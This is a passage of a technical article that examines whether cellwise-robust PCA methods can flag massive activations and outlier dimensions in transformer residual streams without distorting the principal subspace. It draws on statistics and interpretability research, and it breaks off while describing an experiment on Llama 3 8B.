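# Cellwise-robust PCA for neural network activations: can extreme entries be flagged without distorting the principal directions?

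## Principal components and the activation matrix

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses a large table of numbers into a few directions, those along which the rows vary most. Researchers who study how language models work internally often apply it to activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and output. A few activations can be far larger than the rest, and because PCA measures variation using squares, they can determine its leading direction. Statisticians have built versions of PCA for tables with scattered bad entries. Two of them, MacroPCA (2019) and cellPCA (2024), assess each entry separately, so that one bad entry does not require discarding the whole row. Could such a method flag the extreme entries in a language model's activations without letting them distort the principal directions set by the other entries? Nobody appears to have published results from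 applying either method to a transformer's activations, so any answer has to combine theory, simulations and measurements on real models.

### From text to a table of numbers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write layer $\ell$ as

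$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps. The running vector $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. After any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. It follows that a very large number, once a layer has added it to some coordinate, stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

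To get an activation matrix, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model on some text, and stacks the residual-stream vectors as rows. The result has $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, one per coordinate. A single entry, the value of one coordinate for one token, is a cell. (Some authors, Barez and colleagues among them, store tokens as columns, which changes the formulas but not the results.)

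Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, gave six open models prompts for simple word tasks, such as naming an antonym or a capital city, with 200 prompts per task. They recorded the residual stream of every token at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, each row has 4,096 cells. Before running PCA, they rescaled every row to length 1 and subtracted each column's mean. PCA requires only the centring, but the rescaling matters when there are extreme values. After rescaling, no cell can exceed 1, but if a row had one enormous value, that value is now close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.

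Rows can also be averages over many tokens. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer questions in the role of a bard, a consultant, a ghost and about 270 other characters, and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers. Their matrices had between 377 and 463 rows, depending on the model. Averaging dilutes an extreme value that occurs on one token, but not a value that is large on every token.

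### Two definitions of PCA

Choose a number $k$ smaller than $d$. PCA places a flat $k$-dimensional space among the rows and assigns to each row $x_i$ a point $\hat{x}_i$ in that space, in such a way that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}\right)^2$$

is as small as possible. The flat space is the principal subspace, and the difference $x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the cellwise residual. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Robust Principal Components by Casewise and Cellwise Weighting*, the paper that introduced cellPCA, start from this sum and then replace the square with a function that stops growing, which amounts to giving each cell a weight between 0 and 1. With the square left in place, one residual of 100 costs as much as 10,000 residuals of 1, and the fit will go a long way to avoid it.

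The second definition uses the covariance matrix $S$ of the columns. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the rows along its eigenvector. The first principal direction, PC1, is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to PC1, and so on. The two definitions agree because of Pythagoras' theorem. When the columns have mean zero, the squared length of a row equals the squared length of its projection onto the subspace plus its squared distance from the subspace. The total squared length of the rows is fixed, so the subspace with the smallest total squared distance also has the largest projected variance.

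Explained variance is the share of the total that the first $k$ directions account for:

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

Analysts commonly raise $k$ until this share passes a threshold such as 80% or 90%. In Lee and Vijayan's data, 30 of several thousand possible components explained 40% to 90% of the variance. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components to reach 70%.

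### The subspace and the directions inside it

Minimising the sum of squares determines the subspace but not the axes within it. If the columns of $V$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, any rotation of them within it gives the same fitted points. Centofanti and colleagues therefore describe the subspace by its projection matrix $P = VV^\top$, which is unique, while $V$ is not. Defining the principal directions also requires choosing the axes in order of decreasing variance, each along the direction of greatest remaining variance. If two eigenvalues are equal, the corresponding directions are not unique, and if they are nearly equal, a slight change in the data can rotate those directions by a large angle.

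To say how far a subspace has moved, one needs an angle between subspaces. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, a review of the statistical field, use the largest angle. For subspaces $A$ and $B$, shifted so that both pass through the origin,

$$\mathrm{maxangle}(A,B)=\max_{a\in A,\ \|a\|=1}\ \Bigl(\min_{b\in B,\ \|b\|=1}\mathrm{angle}(a,b)\Bigr).$$

This is the largest angle between any direction in $A$ and the direction in $B$ nearest to it. It is 0 when the two subspaces are identical, and 90 degrees when $A$ contains a direction perpendicular to all of $B$, which means the new fit has lost that direction entirely. For $k=1$ it is the ordinary angle between two lines. The measure is strict, because a 30-dimensional fit that loses one direction and keeps the other 29 intact scores 90 degrees, the same as a fit that loses all 30.

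A classical inequality, the Davis–Kahan theorem, ties this angle to the eigenvalues. In the version that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, if contamination changes the covariance matrix from $\Sigma$ to $\widehat\Sigma$, the largest angle $\Theta$ between the old and new subspaces satisfies

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{2\,\|\widehat\Sigma-\Sigma\|}{\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}}.$$

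The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue the fit keeps and the first it drops, and it does not include gaps among the kept eigenvalues. When this gap is wide, the subspace can therefore stay nearly fixed while the individual directions within it rotate substantially. *SuperPCA* (2026) addresses the same difficulty. When several leading signals have similar strength, error bounds for single components become uninformative, so the paper instead bounds how well a larger estimated subspace contains the directions of interest.

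### What interpretability researchers use PCA for

Barez and colleagues trace the use of PCA on neural network activations to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

PCA is now used to count the dimensions in which activations vary. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which five hidden processes ran side by side. Their theory predicted that activations would vary in 10 dimensions if the model tracked the processes separately, and in 242 if it tracked every combination jointly. After training, 11 principal components explained 95% of the variance. They also let one process vary at a time, ran PCA on the resulting activations, and measured how far the five subspaces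 overlapped. Neither the dimension count nor the overlap depends on the order of the directions within a subspace.

Other work does depend on the order of the components. Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 of their role matrices as running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble the default AI assistant. Role positions along PC1 correlate above 0.92 between every pair of their three models. Agreement is weaker on later components. On PC3, two of the models correlate at 0.56, and both are nearly perpendicular to the third. Lu and colleagues recommend that others compute the assistant direction from a difference of means, because PC1 may not be that direction in a new model. They also tested the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

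Such a test is necessary because a direction with high variance may not be meaningful. The survey by Barez and colleagues states PCA's working assumption as "Variance aligns with features", where a feature is a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept, and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, much of what matters depends on context, so variance over the whole dataset does not capture it. Second, PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, but real features correlate and overlap. In recent benchmarks for steering and concept detection, PCA did worse than most baselines. It did better in some tests of locating variables within a model, but still generally trailed simple methods that learn from labelled examples.

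Controlled experiments show the mismatch in both directions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by an easy rule and by a hard one, and did both without error on new data. The easy rule explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard rule about 5%. The top components separated the inputs by the easy rule but showed almost no trace of the hard one, although the network relied on both. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) shows the converse, comparing PCA with a method that accounts for what later layers use. In a middle layer, over five training runs, the PCA basis contained around 14 directions with no apparent effect on later computation, compared with 3 for the other method.

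Lee and Vijayan found that components can differ greatly in how much they affect a model's answer. They ranked their 30 components by how well a simple linear formula predicted the answer along each one, then shifted the last token by the same amount along either the best three or the worst three. In three of the four models, shifts along the best three changed the answer in 96% to 100% of trials, while shifts along the worst three changed it in 1% to 25%. The fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, responded less, and on one task hardly at all.

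Distortion here means the angle between the subspace (or direction) that PCA fits to all the cells and the one it would have fitted if the extreme cells had followed the pattern of the rest. When an extreme value pulls PC1 towards itself, this does not imply that the old PC1 was meaningful or that the new one is noise. Some massive activations, the huge values found in a few coordinates of a few tokens, serve a function in the model.

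### An example with three coordinates

Suppose a table has three uncorrelated columns with variances 4, 1 and 1. PC1 lies along the first coordinate and explains 4/6 of the variance, or 67%. Suppose we then add 100 to the third coordinate in one of every thousand rows, chosen at random.

Adding a value $a$ to a share $f$ of a column's entries increases the column's variance by $f(1-f)a^2$. Here the increase is 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000 = 9.99, which raises the variance of the third coordinate to 10.99, well above the first coordinate's 4. Because the rows were chosen independently of the other two columns, the correlations stay at zero and the eigenvectors still lie along the coordinate axes, but their order changes. Changing one row in every thousand therefore rotates PC1 by 90 degrees, from the first axis to the third.

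PC1 jumps when the third variance overtakes the first, which requires $f(1-f)a^2 > 3$, or $a$ above roughly 55. Below that value, PC1 does not move. In a finite sample, however, chance correlations are never exactly zero, so PC1 rotates quickly around 55 instead of switching at a single value. Rarer contamination must be larger to have the same effect. At one row in 100,000, the threshold rises to about 550.

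Explained variance does not reveal the jump, because PC1 then accounts for 10.99 out of 15.99, or 69%, almost the same share as before. Cellwise residuals also fail to flag the cell with the added 100. A one-dimensional fit along the third axis reproduces the third coordinate of every row exactly, so that cell has a residual of zero, and the ordinary values in the first column now fit badly.

The subspace can behave differently from PC1. We can see this by raising the second variance to 2, so that the first two components define a unique plane, and again adding a value to the third coordinate in one row per thousand.

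| Added value | Variance of third coordinate | PC1 lies along | Plane of PC1 and PC2 contains | Largest angle to the clean plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | first | first and second | 0° |
| 40 | 2.6 | first | first and third | 90° |
| 100 | 11.0 | third | first and third | 90° |

At 40, the plane already excludes the second coordinate, though PC1 has not moved. If the 100 goes into the second coordinate instead, that column's variance rises to about 12 and PC1 turns by 90 degrees, but the plane does not move.

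### Finding the cell, keeping the subspace, keeping the order

The title question thus combines three aims, and a method can meet one without meeting the others. One is to find the extreme cell. In the example this doesn't require PCA, because a value of 100 is obvious in a column whose standard deviation is otherwise 1. But a cellwise outlier is a cell that departs from the pattern set by the other cells, and it need not be extreme in its own column. Hubert and colleagues give examples of both kinds from a dataset of 297 cars. One car has a recorded acceleration time of 0 seconds, which is obviously wrong from that column alone. Another, the Fiat 500 Abarth, has a width that is ordinary among all the cars but too small for a car with its top speed and acceleration. Finding cells of the second kind requires a model of how the columns relate. If PCA supplies that model, the fit must be sound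 before its residuals can be used to identify the right cells.

Another aim is to preserve the principal subspace, as measured by the largest principal angle. This is enough for counting dimensions, compressing activations, or removing a subspace from them. Interpreting PC1 also requires meeting the remaining aim, which is to preserve the directions within the subspace and their order.

Most of the statistical evidence concerns the subspace rather than the individual principal directions. CellPCA estimates the subspace first, then finds the directions by computing a robust covariance matrix of the rows' positions within it and taking the eigenvectors. Centofanti and colleagues report two measures in their simulations, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces and the prediction error on clean cells, but a method could score perfectly on both even if it put PC1 and PC2 in the wrong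 order.

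## Extreme values in transformers: where they sit and what they do

A robust method's ability to flag extreme entries depends on where they sit in the activation matrix. An extreme value may be an isolated cell, large in one coordinate of one token. It may belong to a row that is unusual as a whole, which in language models is usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a period or a line break. Or it may belong to a column, called an outlier dimension, whose values are large or vary widely for most tokens. Any of these can distort ordinary PCA, but a robust method has to treat them differently because it estimates what is normal from the majority of the entries.

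A two-step check can distinguish outlier dimensions, isolated extreme cells and extreme rows. The first step is to look down the column of a cell that is far larger than the rest. If most tokens have large values there, the coordinate is an outlier dimension. If only a few do, the second step is to hide the extreme cells in that row and compare the remaining cells with the pattern of the other rows. If the remaining cells follow that pattern, only the hidden cells were extreme; otherwise, the whole row is. The result can depend on the sample, because the first token is one row in 4,096 in a long document but one row in ten when each prompt has ten tokens. It is therefore safer to count first tokens separately.

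### Outlier dimensions

Researchers first noticed extreme values in particular columns of the activation matrix, which correspond to coordinates. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that disabling a few coordinates in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, sharply reduced performance, although the change affected less than 0.0001% of the parameters. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few coordinates dominated the usual measures of similarity between tokens and often reacted to periods and to the first position. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the BERT experiment. Disabling two outlier dimensions cut accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random ones had no effect.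 The size of the values in the outlier dimensions also correlated with how often a token occurs in the training data.

Dettmers and colleagues (2022) also encountered extreme values in *LLM.int8()*, while trying to store activations with 8 bits each. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. The share of token positions with such values rose from 35% at 6 billion parameters to 75% at 6.7 billion. A sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 outlier values across the whole model, all in at most 7 coordinates. They measured the inputs to the attention and feed-forward modules, so their threshold of 6 does not carry over directly to the residual stream.

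### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a much rarer kind of extreme value and gave it its current name. They loosely defined an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same activation matrix. They ran several open models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens and recorded the residual stream after every layer.

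| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

The largest values in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000. LLaMA2-7B has at most four extreme values per sequence, out of nearly 17 million cells in a matrix of 4,096 tokens by 4,096 coordinates. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest values are 1,264 and 781, and the next largest is 51.

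Massive activations occur in the same coordinates for every input, but the tokens that have them depend on the model. In some models, including GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break does too. Others, such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, also have them on other delimiters and on words with little meaning. In long inputs, these tokens are mostly near the beginning. The values appear abruptly after one early layer (the second in LLaMA2-7B), stay nearly constant through the middle layers, and fade in the last few.

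Sun and colleagues showed that massive activations and outlier dimensions are separate, although they look alike in a plot of the largest values. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it met the criteria from *LLM.int8()* on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Both kinds of extreme value also occur in vision transformers. CLIP and DINOv2 have fewer than four massive activations per image, in fixed coordinates but on varying image patches. MAE has no massive activations, but its coordinate 927 is large for every patch.

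It is harder to say whether a massive activation is an extreme cell or part of an extreme row. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel measured a cosine similarity above 0.99 between any two tokens in first position, against 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. The whole row may be unusual, but one huge shared value is enough to produce such a figure. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages about 2,557, and its square is 6.5 million. If all the other cells in the row had magnitude 1.1, which 99% of cells do not reach, their squares would total only about 5,000. Near-perfect similarity between two such rows is therefore almost no evidence about their ordinary cells, so the check above hides the extreme ones first.

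### What happens without them

To find out whether the values matter, Sun and colleagues replaced them at the layer where massive activations first appear and let the remaining layers compute as usual. They set each of those few cells either to zero or to its average over 100 sequences. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

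| Model | Intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on the presence of the massive activations, but not on their small variations from text to text. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation in magnitude averages −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that these cells act as biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

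The constants take effect through attention. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives much attention but carries little meaning. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. These tokens contribute almost the same vector to the attention output of every other token, which amounts to adding a constant. Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which supply such a constant directly. The model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. They ran this experiment only at GPT-2 scale.

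### How the values arise

An untrained model has no massive activations. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed their growth in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. They tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median, averaged over ten text sequences. In the first few and last few layers the ratio tended to peak early and then decline. In the middle layers of the larger models it rose roughly logarithmically and was still rising when training ended. One formula described both shapes,

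$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t)+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step, and it accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers. With five constants fitted separately to every layer, this describes the curves without explaining them.

The final ratio also varied with model size, from 83 in the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) to 3,200 in the largest (12 billion). The small model's top values stand out clearly in a plot, but they are below 100 and so don't meet the 2024 definition. A flagging method should therefore compare each cell with the others in the same matrix rather than rely on a fixed cut-off.

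*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the jump to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Before its feed-forward network (the MLP of the previous section), the layer applies RMSNorm, which divides a token's row by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The first token's larger coordinates coincide with large factors, so its row leaves this step bigger than the others. The feed-forward network then amplifies it much further. From that layer on, the first token's row points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Qwen3-4B does not put a special start token before the text, so the first token varies from one input to the next, and this nearly constant direction must come from the model's computation.

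The single-layer account mostly holds for other models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early modules create the extreme values in each of the Llama and Qwen models they examined. They also found that, near the last layer, one or a few modules add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the row to its normal scale.

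The first token triggers the jump because it can attend only to itself. Attention usually mixes information from many tokens, but for the first token it reduces to a linear map that is the same for every text. This map moves the row towards the direction that the feed-forward network amplifies. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each word of the vocabulary in first position, more than 98% of them developed massive activations in every model. Periods and line breaks behave similarly because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

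Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the cause to one input coordinate. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token's row reaches the critical feed-forward network with a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894, while every other coordinate is below 2 in magnitude. The network computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\bigr),$$

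where $h$ is the input row, the $W$ are learned matrices, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones towards zero. If one coordinate of $h$ has a large value $x$, both factors grow in proportion to $x$, so their product grows with its square:

$$y = x^2\,y^* + o(x^2).$$

The vector $y^*$ depends only on the learned weights. In this model it is almost exactly parallel to one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and that column has a few entries far larger than the rest. Mao and colleagues also fed the network random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two comparison coordinates.

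They found such a coordinate in all six models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also corrected part of the earlier account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which assumed that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for these tokens. This assumption was approximately true in only one of the six models.

The massive coordinates always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions because the network adds a multiple of one fixed vector. This also makes it harder to distinguish an extreme cell from an extreme row, since the vector is large in a few coordinates but may be nonzero in the others. If its largest entry adds 400, an entry a thousand times smaller adds 0.4, about the size of an ordinary activation. A first-token row could then depart from the usual pattern in many cells, even after an analyst has masked the massive ones. Whether this happens has to be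 measured in each model.

### Models that reduce them

The size of the largest values depends heavily on model design and training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models, changing one setting at a time. The standard version, with 7 billion parameters, reached a maximum of 3,818. Normalising each module's output before adding it to the residual stream reduced the maximum to 520, and a further change to where the model normalises its inputs reduced it to 92. Training only on predictions with long preceding text raised it above 42,000 in one case. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1 in all of these models.

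The most widely adopted change is gated attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight must go somewhere, often to the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. A head can then contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity improved slightly. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, gating reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar reduction in the much smaller Pythia-410M.

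Attention sinks do not always occur with massive activations, so a strong sink does not prove that the activation matrix contains huge values. When Qiu and colleagues made all heads share one gate, the largest activation dropped to 286, but the first token still received 30% of the attention. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens the sink while greatly reducing the norms of the rows.

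According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), developers cannot add a gate to a finished model without retraining it, so the many open models without gates will keep their massive activations. Newer systems often combine gates with linear attention, which requires less computation and keeps a fixed-size memory of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the large open model Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated full attention in the other 24. In the paper's own test models, which had only about one million parameters, gating did not reproduce the published effect.

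Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined 12 public hybrid models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Massive activations still occurred, but in a new pattern, peaking just before each full-attention layer and often shrinking in between. In one set of research models with 1.3 billion parameters, the level between peaks averaged 18% of the lower neighbouring peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Gates on the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove the pattern, which also appears in Alibaba's gated Qwen3.5 models. The token with the largest value also changed more often from layer to layer than in ordinary transformers. In a PCA of such a model, whether there are extreme entries to flag can therefore depend on the layer, and it is unsafe to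 assume that they occur at the first token.

### Do they fit the statisticians' assumptions?

Statisticians describe bad data with contamination models. Hubert and colleagues write a contaminated row as

$$X_\varepsilon = A\odot X + (\mathbf{1}_d - A)\odot Z.$$

Here $X$ is the clean row, $Z$ is an arbitrary replacement row, $\mathbf{1}_d$ is a row of $d$ ones, and $A$ is a row of zeros and ones. We observe the clean cell where $A$ is one and the replacement where $A$ is zero.

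In the casewise model, all entries of $A$ are equal, so a whole row is either clean or bad, and fewer than half the rows are bad. The independent cellwise model draws each entry of $A$ separately, and a cell in column $j$ is bad with probability $\varepsilon_j$. The mixed model multiplies three such rows, $A = A^{\text{case}}\odot A^{\text{cell}}\odot A^{\text{obs}}$, to allow for bad rows, bad cells and missing values at once. In the basic casewise and cellwise models, which entries are bad does not depend on the clean data.

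LLaMA2-13B has two massive activations per sequence, always in coordinates 2100 and 4743. The cellwise model can account for the fixed coordinates because it allows a different $\varepsilon_j$ for every column. But the two coordinates always spike together on the first token. If each had one extreme value at a random position among 4,096 tokens, both would land on the first token about once in 17 million sequences. Independence therefore fails, because the bad cells depend on each other and on the type of token.

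The casewise model fits better. It makes no assumption about what a bad row looks like, so it can treat a first token with two huge cells as a bad row. This discards more than 5,000 other cells in that row, but little data is lost overall because only one row in 4,096 is bad in long texts.

Massive activations are concentrated in very few rows, which weakens the usual argument for cellwise methods. That argument assumes bad cells are scattered independently. If they occur at rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that a row of $d$ cells contains at least one is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^d$. With 4,096 columns and one bad cell in a thousand, 98% of rows are affected, and discarding them all would leave almost no data. Cellwise methods are more useful for models like Mixtral, where massive activations also occur at delimiters and words such as "and". Discarding those rows would remove particular kinds of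 token from the analysis, whereas flagging two cells in each would keep the rest of the row. Cellwise methods are also more useful when prompts are short, because first tokens then make up a larger share of the matrix.

The mixed model is the closest match overall if we drop the assumption of independence. First tokens are the bad rows, and delimiters are rows with a few bad cells. A robust method is still possible without independence, because worst-case guarantees allow bad cells to be anywhere as long as no column has too many. But simulations with randomly scattered outliers are weaker evidence about transformers than about, say, a table of laboratory measurements with occasional typing errors.

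An outlier dimension fits none of these models if most of its values are large. If 75% of tokens have a large value in some coordinate, a robust method would treat those values as normal and might flag the remaining 25%. Dettmers and colleagues found that nearly all their outlier coordinates were either always positive or always negative, so subtracting the column's mean removes part of the problem. The centered column still has unusually high variance, which calls for a decision about scaling rather than a search for bad cells.

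### Error or function

In robust statistics, an outlier is a value that departs from most of the data, whether or not it is a mistake. Hubert and colleagues note that outliers may be gross errors or "valuable pieces of information". In the car data described earlier, the Fiat's narrow width was an outlier but not a mistake. Massive activations are not mistakes either. The model computes them, later layers use them, and setting them to zero ruins its predictions.

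Researchers disagree about how much this function matters, but their positions are compatible. A model that develops massive activations in training depends on them, although a different model can do without them from the start. The hybrid models provide evidence of this dependence. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer, average accuracy fell by between 21.9% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues call the values indispensable, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard their link with attention sinks as largely an accident of common design choices, because models trained without large values predict text just as well.

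Shi and colleagues found that a milder change can slightly improve performance. They masked some of the first token's coordinates, those with the largest RMSNorm factors, before attention. Masking 10% of the coordinates raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations instead made the model much worse.

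None of this is a reason to avoid flagging the same cells in a PCA, because the analyst works on a recorded copy of the activations after the model has run. The fitting procedure gives a flagged cell a weight near 0 and determines the subspace from the other cells. The experiments with zeros and masks changed a value while the model was running, so every later layer received a different input. Flagging also loses little information about the text, because the massive values barely vary and mainly mark a token as the first one or as a delimiter, which the analyst already knows.

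Giving a cell a weight of 0 makes the fit ignore it as if it were missing. If the analyst instead replaces the cell's value with 0 and leaves its weight at 1, the fit treats that zero as a real observation, which creates a new outlier in a column whose usual values are far from zero.

Flagging massive activations has the same effect as deleting them if a researcher feeds the fitted rows back into the model, for instance to test whether 30 components preserve its behaviour. A fit that excludes the massive activations will usually predict ordinary values in their place. Putting those values into the residual stream removes the massive activations, much as in the experiment that raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity to infinity. The model might then fail even if the 30 components captured everything else. The experiment with mean values suggests that the researcher could avoid this by replacing only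 the unflagged cells and either keeping the flagged ones at their original values or setting them to their averages.

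## How extreme values take over the first component

A single row that is much longer than the others can determine PC1 by itself. A short calculation gives the length at which this happens, and in measurements on real models, first-token rows often exceed it.

### A lower bound on the leading direction

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, consider the activation matrix $X$ of a single text, whose first row $x_0$ belongs to the first token. Let $M=\|x_0\|^2$ be its squared length, $R=\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2$ the total squared length of the other rows, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The quantity

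$$\alpha=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

measures how closely the other rows line up with the first. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular to it and 1 if they are all parallel. The theorem states that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $X$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ M+\alpha R.$$

The squared singular values divide the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions, just as the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix divide the variance.

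For the proof, let $v$ be any unit vector. The rows' projections onto $v$ have total squared length $\|Xv\|^2$. The largest value this can take is $\sigma_1^2$, so any choice of $v$ gives a lower bound on $\sigma_1^2$. When $v=x_0/\|x_0\|$, the direction of the long row, that row contributes its full squared length $M$, and each other row contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The other rows' contributions add up to $\alpha R$.

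Dividing by the total $M+R$ and writing $c=M/R$ gives the share of the leading direction:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\ \ge\ \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

Suppose the first token's row has length 1,000 and every other row has length 10. In a text of 100 tokens, $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 99 × 100 = 9,900, so $c$ is about 101. Even with $\alpha=0$, the leading direction accounts for at least 99% of the total. In a text of 4,096 tokens, $R$ rises to 409,500 and the guaranteed share falls to 71%, or 74% if $\alpha$ is 0.1. With $\alpha=0$, the bound exceeds one half when the long row is more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ times as long as the others, which is about 10 times for 100 tokens and 64 times for 4,096.

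The theorem applies to the matrix as recorded, but PCA first subtracts each column's mean. This centring removes a large value that all rows share, but has little effect on a rare one. If one row out of $n$ lies at distance $D$ from the mean of the others, centring leaves a squared length of $(1-1/n)D^2$ along the line between them. In the 100-token example, centring would remove only 1% of $D^2$.

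The bound also assumes a single long row, but an activation matrix built from many texts has at least one such row per text. If these rows are nearly parallel, as first-token rows usually are, their squared lengths add up along one direction and the argument still holds. Long rows that pointed in different directions would occupy several components. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

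In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equals the measured value, even without the alignment term. The length of the first row therefore explains almost all of the first component's dominance. Only the ratio of that length to the lengths of the other rows matters, and a model can raise this ratio by lengthening the first row or shortening the others. Gemma 7B starts with long rows and then shortens all but the first.

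### Removing the long row from a running model

To test whether the long row causes the dominance, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues zeroed the first-layer MLP's update to the first token in Llama 3 8B and changed nothing else. They chose the MLP because it creates the massive activations.

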